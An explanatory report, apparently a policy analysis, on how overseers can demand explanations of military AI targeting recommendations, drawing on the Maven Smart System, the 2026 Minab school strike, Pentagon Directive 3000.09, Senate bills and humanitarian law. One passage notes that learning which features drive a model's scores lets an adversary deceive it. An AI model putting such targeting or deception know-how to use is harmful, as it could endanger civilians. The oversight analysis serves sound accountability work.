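# Demands for Explanations of Military AI Decisions and Their Effect on System Design

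## What counts as explaining a military AI decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, and sometimes to attack them. Many of the models are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow the path from input to output even with full access to the model. Overseers are still entitled to question these systems' decisions. They include the operator, the commander who approves a strike, the lawyer who reviews a new weapon, and later perhaps an investigator, a legislature or a court. All of them may ask for an explanation, but they often want different things from it.

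The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought the question to public attention. Their forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures; other counts are somewhat higher. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

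### From sensor data to strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes how American forces choose targets, in a cycle of six phases. A commander first sets objectives and priorities. Analysts then study the adversary's systems, such as its air defences or fuel supply, to find the parts whose loss would matter most. They open an electronic folder for each possible target to hold intelligence, planning and legal information. Intelligence agencies may vet the entry, but only for objects that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may also have civilian uses. A validation board checks that the target fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Subordinate commanders and others then propose validated targets for a given period, and the joint force commander approves a ranked list. Planners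 match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, units carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list. Targets that turn up during current operations go through a faster version of the process.

A target nomination is a proposal to treat a particular object or person as a target. The doctrine requires the people who nominate a target to give planners details about it and the "analytical reasoning" that links it to the effect the commander wants. This reasoning is an argument about the target, and analysts are not expected to describe the brain processes that led them to it.

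AI mainly helps analysts find targets, rank them and match weapons to them. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses computer vision to locate and identify objects in satellite imagery, video and radar data, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The Maven Smart System combines these detections with other data. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes it as a decision-support program that helped US forces identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons to use on them. Decision-support software proposes or ranks options for a person to approve. The gain is mostly speed. A former director of the agency that runs Project Maven said that a 20-person team using both tools had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

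An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, points out that this definition, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense share, covers weapons that are decades old. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions, and close-in weapon systems pick out incoming missiles largely by speed and heading. Most of these weapons contain no AI, and anyone with the manual can understand their targeting rules. An autonomous weapon is therefore not necessarily opaque, while a decision-support system can be opaque even if a person approves every strike. But autonomy does limit when people can ask for explanations. An operator cannot ask for reasons between selection and attack, so overseers have to put their questions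 before the weapon goes into use or afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system combines satellite images, drone video and radio intercepts, and nominates a two-storey building on the edge of a town as a militia command post, with a score of 0.87. If the developers have calibrated the score, about 87 in every 100 nominations with that score are correct. Without calibration, the score may only mean that this building ranks above one with 0.80. Even a calibrated score describes nominations as a group, so it cannot show whether this one is correct.

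### Three kinds of opacity

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, draws on computer science to separate three obstacles to understanding: intentional concealment, technological illiteracy, and a cognitive mismatch between the model and human reasoning. He expects all three to affect military systems.

A legislator may never learn what data went into the 0.87 because the military classifies it, which is the problem of concealment. Illiteracy would remain a problem even if the military declassified everything, since few people could understand the technical documents. The mismatch is a problem even for the engineer who built the system. A neural network may pass an image through millions of arithmetical operations, governed by millions or billions of parameters, and none of those numbers stands for anything like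 "guard post" or "school". The engineer could print out every step without finding anything a person would recognise as a reason. Sullivan considers this the greatest of the three problems.

It is also the only one that better explanation methods could fix, if they can turn the arithmetic into terms that people use. They might also help with illiteracy, because an operator needs no training in statistics to read "the score depends mostly on the rooftop antenna", though she does need to know how far to trust it. They can do little about concealment. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal transparency, where a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency, where outsiders receive information about it, and finds militaries much more willing to offer the internal kind. Even a perfect explanation of the 0.87 could stay classified for decades,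 because access depends on clearances and disclosure rules.

### Four things an overseer may ask for

An explanation, in the narrow sense, gives the causes of the output. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define it as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. They stress that an explanation doesn't require tracing every signal through the machine, just as a witness doesn't have to describe the activity of her neurons. Testers can instead vary the inputs and observe the output.

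For the building, they might blank out the rooftop antenna in the images and run the case again. The score might drop from 0.87 to 0.41, but only to 0.85 if they remove the parked trucks instead. If the system nominates anything above 0.70, the antenna was decisive and the trucks hardly mattered. If a similar house two streets away scored 0.45 and has no antenna, that answers the question about similar cases. The difficulty, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss at some length, is that the model receives pixels, so somebody has to connect them with the word "antenna", usually by using many labelled examples. This is manageable when overseers know in advance which terms they will ask about, but much harder when an investigator asks a year later about a term that nobody recorded.

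Explanations of this kind can come from an interpretable model or be produced post hoc. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for people to read its actual reasoning directly, like a scoring sheet that adds up fixed points for an antenna and for armed guards. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. The antenna test is one such method. Another, which Marijan describes, fits a surrogate such as a short decision tree to the opaque model's predictions, so that people can read the tree. A language model can also write a few sentences about its own answer, and Airwars reported in March 2026 that the Maven Smart System used a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what really caused the output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define a measurable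 version for an explanation that supplies a simple rule. If the model predicts ŷ for an input x and the rule predicts ỹ, the explanation is locally faithful when ỹ and ŷ still agree after small changes to x.

A justification consists of reasons that show the decision was right or lawful. In brief, the legal reasons here would be that the building was a military objective at the time of the attack, that the attackers had done what was feasible to verify this, and that the civilian harm they expected was not excessive. The number 0.87 is at most evidence that the building is a command post, and is not itself any of these reasons.

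An audit record is a stored log of the data, software version, outputs and human actions behind a decision. In the example, it would show which version of the model ran, that the newest satellite image was four months old, and that the operator had the folder open for 40 seconds before she passed it on. People can often reconstruct some of their reasoning from memory, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems do not automatically store information about their decisions, so designers have to plan in advance to record it.

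Without a record, investigators may be unable to establish whether AI was used in a strike, let alone why a model produced its output. In February 2024 a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets of the more than 85 strikes carried out that night. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the officer had meant.

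Test results are evidence of how a system performs over many cases. They can show that a system makes fewer errors than human analysts, or that it does badly in certain conditions. According to Airwars, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, so an overseer would want to know what terrain the testers used before relying on a good average. By its nature, such evidence "cannot be used to assign blame or innocence surrounding a particular decision," as Doshi-Velez and colleagues put it. Using a system also doesn't automatically produce this evidence. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries that do not assess the effects of AI-supported operations cannot say whether their tools make things better or worse.

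### Who needs which answer

| Overseer | Question about the building | What serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What should I check before I pass this on? | Explanation of the main factors, with test results for similar terrain |
| Weapons reviewer | How often is the system wrong, and where? | Test results |
| Investigator | What did the system and the people have in front of them, and what did they do? | Audit record, then an explanation from re-running the stored case |
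| Legislator | Why did our forces attack this building, and who checked? | Justification, with the audit record behind it |

The operator has the least time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the window for reviewing a target is "exceedingly small", so an explanation that takes ten minutes to read won't help her. Knowing that the score depends on the antenna could help, because it gives her one thing to check again. The weapons reviewer works months or years earlier, when a state examines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. At that point nobody has nominated the building, so there is no score of 0.87 to explain. The reviewer can examine sample explanations, but must rely mainly on evidence of how the system behaves in general.

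In a letter of 12 March 2026, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and more than a hundred other members of the U.S. House of Representatives sent the defence secretary ten questions about the Iran campaign. They asked what the target at Minab was and why the decision was made to strike. They also asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, whether a human had verified it, and at what point human review took place. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) also asked how the military had selected the target, "including any role artificial intelligence played". These are requests for a justification and a record. None of the ten House questions concerns how a model arrived at an output, so a list of feature weights would not have answered them.

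### Explanation without justification, and the reverse

Suppose the antenna finding is correct and complete, and the system scored the building 0.87 because of the antenna. Suppose also that the building is a clinic that uses the antenna to talk to its ambulances, as a quick look at a current map would have shown. The explanation would be true, but the attack would still be unjustified. Better explanation methods would not justify it, although the explanation might have prompted someone to ask who else in the town has an antenna.

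The Minab strike roughly fits this pattern. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that a preliminary US inquiry traced the strike to outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school as part of the neighbouring naval base, although it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. In a U.S. Senate letter, Tim Kaine cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the label as early as 2019 and that the military had kept revalidating the target. AI's role is still unsettled. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the error, but by October Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

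If Maven did recommend the school because the database listed it as military, saying so would be a faithful explanation, but it would not settle whether the strike was lawful. Just Security argues that a sincere but negligent belief does not make such a strike lawful, since the school's civilian use was visible in unclassified satellite images. The charge concerns what officers could have checked but did not. To assess it, an investigator needs the history of the data, including who raised the doubt in 2019 and what happened to it.

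A strike can also be justified when no one can explain the output that prompted it. For example, the system may score the building 0.87 for reasons no engineer can work out, and the operator may treat the nomination as a tip. Analysts then send a drone, watch armed men come and go for two days and match the intercepts to a known commander, and a lawyer confirms that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The strike may then be fully justified, because the justification rests on evidence that people gathered and can read for themselves. If the drone is unavailable and the attack has to go ahead within the hour, the score may be the only ground for it. The case for striking then depends on knowing what the score rests on or how often scores like it have been right.

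## What overseers can demand today

An overseer needs a rule or a power that obliges the military to tell her what a score like 0.87 is based on. Few such rules exist, and most are internal policies. Commanders and weapons reviewers are in the best position to get an answer, because they can withhold approval until they receive a satisfactory one. Investigators, legislators and judges usually get involved after a strike, and depend on what others recorded and are willing to release.

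### Operators, commanders and weapons reviewers

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to give hardware and software "appropriate" safety features, protection against tampering, and human-machine interfaces and controls. It had no clause on explanation. The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) kept these requirements and added that the underlying technology and data must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

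The new clause applies to technologies and data sources, and does not mention individual outputs. A programme office could arguably comply by giving a good general account of the model and its training data, even if nobody could find out why the model scored a particular building 0.87. The clause also requires the technology to be explainable *by* personnel, which suggests that someone on the military's own staff must understand it well enough to explain it. The military would therefore need in-house expertise, but the clause gives an operator no right to receive an explanation.

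"Appropriate" applies to the whole list, and the directive ties it to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. A system that attacks buildings should therefore be more explainable than one that jams radars. This is sensible, but the directive sets no minimum and no measure of faithfulness, so reviewers have no fixed standard for finding that a system falls short. It leaves some of the task of setting standards to the Pentagon's chief AI officer and its research under secretary, who are to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI ethics principles. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, similarly complained to Congress that the directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote.

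The word "relevant" determines who may ask, but the directive does not list who qualifies. Testers and the lawyers who review weapons surely do, and operators and commanders probably do. It is less clear whether an investigator from another command does. Legislators and judges are not the department's personnel, so the clause gives them no right to ask.

Both versions include a paragraph on operators. The 2012 version required the interface to provide "traceable feedback on system status". The 2023 version requires the feedback to be "transparent" and calls for the interface to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. An operator can therefore insist on knowing what the system is doing, but neither version entitles her to know why it is doing it.

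The 2023 directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which the 2012 text did not. This appears to exclude decision-support software such as Maven, which does not itself control a munition. If so, the explainability clause does not apply to the software at the centre of the argument over Iran. The Pentagon's AI ethics principles do apply to it. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but does not mention explainability.

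Weapons reviewers have more leverage than operators. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before they enter service. These officials can refuse if the evidence is poor. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. A guided bomb therefore needs no senior review under the directive, even if a person chose its target on an opaque model's recommendation. The ordinary acquisition and legal reviews still apply.

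A commander hardly needs the directive to demand an explanation. Joint doctrine already requires the people who nominate a target to explain their reasoning, and a commander can decline to approve a strike until they do. Time is the main obstacle. At the pace of the first day in Iran, one officer reviewing every target in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Commanders divide this work among themselves and their staffs and prepare many targets in advance, but nobody could have questioned a model at length about each one.

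These rules may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The White House memorandum also ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. No revised version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains in force. The directive's definitions will matter as much as its explainability clause because they determine which systems the clause covers. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than starting again.

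### What allied governments have promised

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle headed "Explainability and Traceability", under which AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. Either NATO or individual members may do the checking. Despite the heading, the text promises only that applications will be understandable, and only "appropriately" so. The principle is a political commitment among governments and gives operators and investigators no procedure for enforcing it.

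Britain's written policy goes further than the American one. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, to put into practice five ethical principles from 2022. Under the principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in the means for them to do so. Because it mentions outputs, the rule covers a single score, which the American wording does not clearly do. JSP 936 also applies to AI across British defence, not only to weapons, so it would be hard to argue that a decision-support system is exempt. But like the American wording, it relies on the loose terms "appropriately" and "relevant", and because it is internal policy, the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament.

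The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, has the widest membership, with endorsements from more than 50 states. It is not legally binding, but it calls for methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation that relevant defence personnel can see into and audit. It does not mention explainability, although the Pentagon had put the word into its own directive only three weeks earlier. This is probably because the declaration borrowed from the Pentagon's older "traceable" principle, whose wording is almost the same. The weaker commitment is also much easier to meet, since a state can thoroughly document a neural network's training data, tests and design history without being able to explain any of its outputs.

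### Investigators

Military investigators can usually order people to give statements and units to hand over files, but the files may not exist. Directive 3000.09 requires "auditable" technology and makes the Pentagon's testing director set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, but its policy section does not expressly require a log of each engagement. The directive also probably does not apply to decision-support systems. The US military was not obviously in breach of it when it replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

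The Pentagon's inspector general has broader powers than a unit's own investigator, including the power to subpoena documents from contractors. But under the Inspector General Act, the defence secretary may stop an inquiry that would need access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if necessary to protect national security. The secretary must then tell Congress. An investigation of an AI-assisted strike would almost always involve both kinds of material, so it could proceed only as long as the secretary allowed it.

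### Legislatures

Individual members of Congress can do little more than write letters, as they did after Minab, and officials can ignore the letters. A committee can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and restrict money, but the majority controls subpoenas, and enforcing one against the executive branch can take years.

Congress also has a few standing rights to information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* highlights two relevant parts of the fiscal 2026 act, a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. These provisions help legislators follow policy and programmes but do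 not entitle them to the reasons behind a particular target nomination.

Three Senate bills from June 2026 would create more specific duties:

- The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4682, comes from Mark Kelly of Arizona. It covers autonomous weapons and any other "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates.
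- The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, comes from Adam Schiff of California. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets.
- The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, comes from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York. It covers "high-consequence" uses, among them "target recommendation for lethal operations".

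| Bill | What people must be able to understand | What the military must record | Limits on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4682 | "weapon system status and decision logic" | "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" | "to the maximum extent practicable", for both |
| S. 4697 | Technologies and data sources | The same three things, and the name of the accountable commander | "to the greatest extent possible" for explainability, and no such limit for records |
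| S. 4656 | "the basis for significant system outputs or recommendations" | Logs and retained records that can support oversight and investigation | "to the extent technically feasible" for understanding, and "as appropriate to the application" for both |

"Decision logic" is the most demanding requirement in the table, but neither of the bills that use the term defines it. Its meaning is clear enough for an older weapon such as a close-in gun, because a log can record the gun's rule on speed and heading along with the measurements. An opaque model has no such rule to record. For the two-storey building in the earlier example, the Pentagon might store only the score of 0.87 and the threshold of 0.70, and call that the logic. It might add a post-hoc explanation that names the rooftop antenna. Or it might keep the exact model and inputs, so that investigators could run the case again. Keeping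 the model and inputs would be by far the most useful, but a court or an inspector would have trouble showing that the term requires it.

S. 4682 requires records detailed enough for a review, after the engagement, of whether the military complied with the bill's rules on human responsibility and lawful use. A bare score would hardly be enough for that. S. 4697 has a similar test and doesn't limit it to what is practicable, so its records clause is the firmest of the three. Its explainability clause is weaker. It mostly repeats the Pentagon's directive, but adds "to the greatest extent possible" and limits access to personnel with the necessary clearance.

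The limits matter most for opaque models. If nobody can faithfully explain a neural network's output, an explanation is not "technically feasible", and S. 4656 would not require one. A stricter bill might have forced the Pentagon to choose a model that is easier to explain. As drafted, all three bills let the military pick a model first and then explain it as far as possible. Their sponsors may well have wanted this, since an unconditional requirement could rule out the image-recognition systems that armed forces already depend on.

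Some of the less prominent clauses could be more useful to an overseer. S. 4697 would require systems to show operators the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs" in real time or nearly so. A warning that the newest satellite image is four months old requires no insight into the model, and the preliminary inquiry blamed out-of-date information at Minab. S. 4682 would set up a central store of incidents, including cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent and nobody attacked it. Investigators might learn more from these near misses than from the few strikes that become public. S. 4656 would require the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees, normally 15 days before it first deploys a category of high-consequence AI, and to identify the people accountable for it.

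The three bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which was writing its version of the annual defence authorization act, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), Kelly had a provision on human authority over lethal force added to that bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* traces most of the committee's language to Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It quotes a duty to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and a requirement that systems let commanders and operators exercise ultimate human responsibility. The first phrase would put the directive's standard into statute, so the Pentagon could not drop it unilaterally, though the Pentagon would still interpret "appropriate".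 Neither phrase is about explanation.

The House focused on the gap in the directive's scope. Its bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill expressly includes target development and matching weapons to targets, so it would cover Maven. The House Armed Services Committee listed a section on updating the policy for "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems" in its subcommittee's draft. The Pentagon would decide the content of the guidelines.

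The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators can drop or rewrite anything in the earlier versions, so the clauses described here indicate what each chamber wanted, not what will become law. The compromise was still a bill on that date, so no legislator or investigator could yet rely on it.

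### Courts

The American case closest to a demand for an algorithm's reasons is *Zaidan v. Trump*. Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist with Al Jazeera, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued in 2017 over their alleged places on a US "kill list". Zaidan relied on leaked slides that listed him as an example of a person flagged by SKYNET, a National Security Agency program that searched telephone records for patterns typical of terrorist couriers. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militants for his work, which could account for the pattern. Kareem alleged that he had narrowly survived five air strikes in 2016. Both men asked the court to order their removal from the list and to give them a chance to contest their inclusion.

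In June 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims because he lacked standing, which requires a claimant to plausibly show an injury that the defendant caused. The slides made it plausible that an algorithm had flagged him, but not that officials had then decided to kill him. She let Kareem's constitutional claims continue because an American citizen has a right to due process before the government takes his life.

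The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Collyer dismissed the rest of the case in September 2019 because she could not decide whether Kareem was a target without using the protected information. In January 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington found that Kareem lacked standing too. Given how many forces were fighting in Syria, he had not plausibly alleged that the United States was behind the attacks. The appeals court vacated the secrecy ruling and ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the privilege would defeat a claim by a plaintiff who had standing.

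The two obstacles reinforce each other. A court will not hear a person's case until he shows that the military selected him, but the proof is in the classified record he is suing to obtain. A more explainable model would not have helped either journalist, because neither got as far as asking how SKYNET worked.

Judges also have limited means of checking a claim of secrecy. The Supreme Court recognised the modern state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused because the plane had carried secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment.

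In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the policy of killing suspected militants in the occupied territories, in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. The court did not ban the practice, but it held that the army needs well-founded information about a person's identity and activities before an attack. It also held that an independent investigation must afterwards examine how precise the identification was and the circumstances of the attack. Judges may then review the findings.

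The judgment predates today's targeting software, but its reasoning applies to such software too. If a system gave a person a high score, an investigator assessing how precisely the army identified him has to find out what information the score was based on, or at least how often such scores are right. This comes closer than anything in American case law to a judicial demand for the grounds of a target nomination. However, the judgment covers attacks on particular people and gives less guidance on attacks on buildings. Investigations can also be slow. The official commission on the 2002 killing of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, reported in 2011. After that long, a military that kept no archive of old model versions would be unable to re-run the one it had used.

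### States among themselves

No treaty obliges one state to explain an AI-assisted attack to another. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons, but not to publish the results. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

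The experts have little agreed language on explanation to build on. The 11 guiding principles that the same forum adopted in 2019 require humans to remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, and call for "a responsible chain of human command and control". None of them requires a system to be explainable. Even if the new rules include such a requirement, the talks are about autonomous weapons, so a state could accept the rules in full and still not have to explain to anyone the software that its analysts use to find targets.

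### How secrecy limits each demand

Militaries have a stronger reason to classify explanations than to classify most test results, because the details an operator uses to check a model's output can also help an enemy deceive the model. An enemy gains little from learning that a model succeeds 90% of the time, but if he learns that rooftop antennas largely determine its scores, he can take down his own or put one on a school.

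Access to an explanation therefore depends on clearance. Operators, commanders and reviewers usually have it, although special compartments can exclude even a cleared officer. Members of the armed services committees can receive classified briefings, and S. 4682 would give them one on AI incidents at least every six months. But they can't tell voters what they learn, and other overseers, such as a judge or a victim's lawyer, may never get access at all. The three bills would leave this arrangement largely intact, but S. 4682 would require public standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, which outsiders could at least use to judge whether the Pentagon is testing for the right things.

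Contractors can withhold information even from officials with the necessary security clearances. When a company develops software at its own expense, the US government usually buys only limited rights to it, and for commercial products often just the standard licence. A Pentagon engineer may then have no right to inspect a model's parameters or training data. Access is harder still when one supplier builds on another's product. Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, so a question about the language model's answer could involve two companies and two sets of contract terms.

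The Pentagon can address much of this when it buys a system by paying for access and for the preservation of old versions. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to help by requiring contractors to justify restrictions on technical data. Until now, the government has had to show that a restriction is unwarranted. S. 4656 would require suppliers of frontier models to report security breaches and "materially concerning model behavior" to the Pentagon, while protecting trade secrets in the reports. Both measures would help investigators inside the department much more than they would help courts or the public.

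In coalitions, secrecy between governments can also limit what overseers see. When states share intelligence, the one that supplied it normally controls who else sees it. The 2023 directive applies American disclosure rules to foreign sales of autonomous weapons, so a buyer may receive a weapon without the data its own reviewers would need to explain it. NATO's principle does not solve this, because a member may check its own system and give its allies only the result.

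The Dutch bombing of Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015 shows how relying on an ally's intelligence can limit oversight, although AI was not the issue there. Dutch aircraft hit an Islamic State bomb factory, and the secondary explosion killed at least 70 civilians. An official Dutch commission concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended on American intelligence for the target without full insight into it. The Dutch parliament could question ministers for years, but they could not disclose information they had never received. If an American AI model had produced the target, Dutch overseers would have needed US permission even to learn which version was used.

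## The view that the law of war requires explanation

Governments can rewrite most of the policies described so far. Some lawyers argue that commanders have a firmer reason than policy to demand an explanation, because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, already obliges them to check what they attack. On this view, a commander who strikes a target that an AI system nominated without explanation can break the law even if the target turns out to be lawful, such as a command post. Scott Sullivan set out much of this argument in his essay for the Lieber Institute, and humanitarian organisations have called for explainability on related grounds.

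### The argument from the duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The argument has four steps:

1. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target.
2. They cannot verify a nomination without some grasp of why the system made it.
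3. An opaque model's output gives them no such grasp.
4. Attackers who rely on that output alone therefore fail in their duty.

In the example of the two-storey building, the officer sees only a score of 0.87. She can't tell whether it is based on the rooftop antenna, a radio intercept or a four-month-old photograph, so she doesn't know what to check. If she had time to find out more but approved the strike anyway, she did not do everything feasible, as Article 57 requires. The article concerns the effort an attacker makes, so she breached it even if the strike happened to turn out well.

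Sullivan is more cautious. He writes that verification is "difficult" when a commander does not know what information led to a nomination or how the system weighed it, but he does not call the resulting attack unlawful.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, argues that people who cannot see when a system's inferences are unreliable cannot meet their legal obligations, because they may be relying on wrong information that they cannot check. The briefing uses opacity to mean both the model's complexity and operators' lack of information about the data, the way sensors and classifiers interact, or details that a supplier treats as trade secrets. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they require explainability and other safeguards.

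The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats weapons and decision-support software differently. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that users of an autonomous weapon must be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty, and that a weapon too opaque for this is indiscriminate by nature and already forbidden by existing law. For decision-support systems, the submission says that outputs "must not" be the sole basis for a legal assessment. It says that developers "should" make these systems explainable, including the link between inputs and outputs and the weight and age of the data. The ICRC therefore does not claim that the law forbids unexplained recommendations, only that attackers may not rely on them alone.

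### What a reasonable commander must know

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not by what investigators learn later. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg applied an early form of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his own. The danger was smaller than he thought, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him. In 2003 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

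The standard excuses a mistake only if it was honest and not careless, and an opaque system can make that hard to judge. Suppose the targeting software has a panel that lists the main factors behind each score, and the officer never opens it. A court could hold that against her, because she had access to those factors. If her government had bought a system without the panel, she would have had less information and, oddly, her legal duty would seem lighter.

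The law defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Human Rights Watch argues that a military that adopts AI to speed up its attacks should not then be able to use a lack of time as an excuse for not checking. By the same reasoning, a state that chooses to buy software it cannot explain should not benefit from its resulting ignorance. This argument is more persuasive against the state than against the officer, who did not choose the software. It would also go too far if it meant that armies could never choose speed, since a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes. The case for speed is weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years.

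The duty also stays the same when information is scarce. In *The Law of Armed Conflict*, Blank (2025) considers forces that lose the technology they now rely on for targeting, and stresses that their core obligations do not change. She expects the law's treatment of reasonableness, doubt and certainty to come under significant pressure.

The protocol's main rule on doubt is in Article 50, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether the person is one. Article 52 has a similar rule for houses, schools and other objects that normally have civilian uses. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule in Article 50 covers only "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information. The United States has not ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon used to deny in its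 Law of War Manual that customary law contained any such presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual, which now instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

A confidence score appears to measure doubt, but it doesn't show the officer what is causing that doubt. A score of 0.87 could result from a blurred image, in which case a drone can take a better one, or from playground markings in the yard, in which case she should probably stop. Because the law attaches consequences to doubt, the need to know its source may be the best legal reason to want an explanation.

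### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Sullivan applies his argument separately to the main rules of targeting, and it is more convincing for some than for others.

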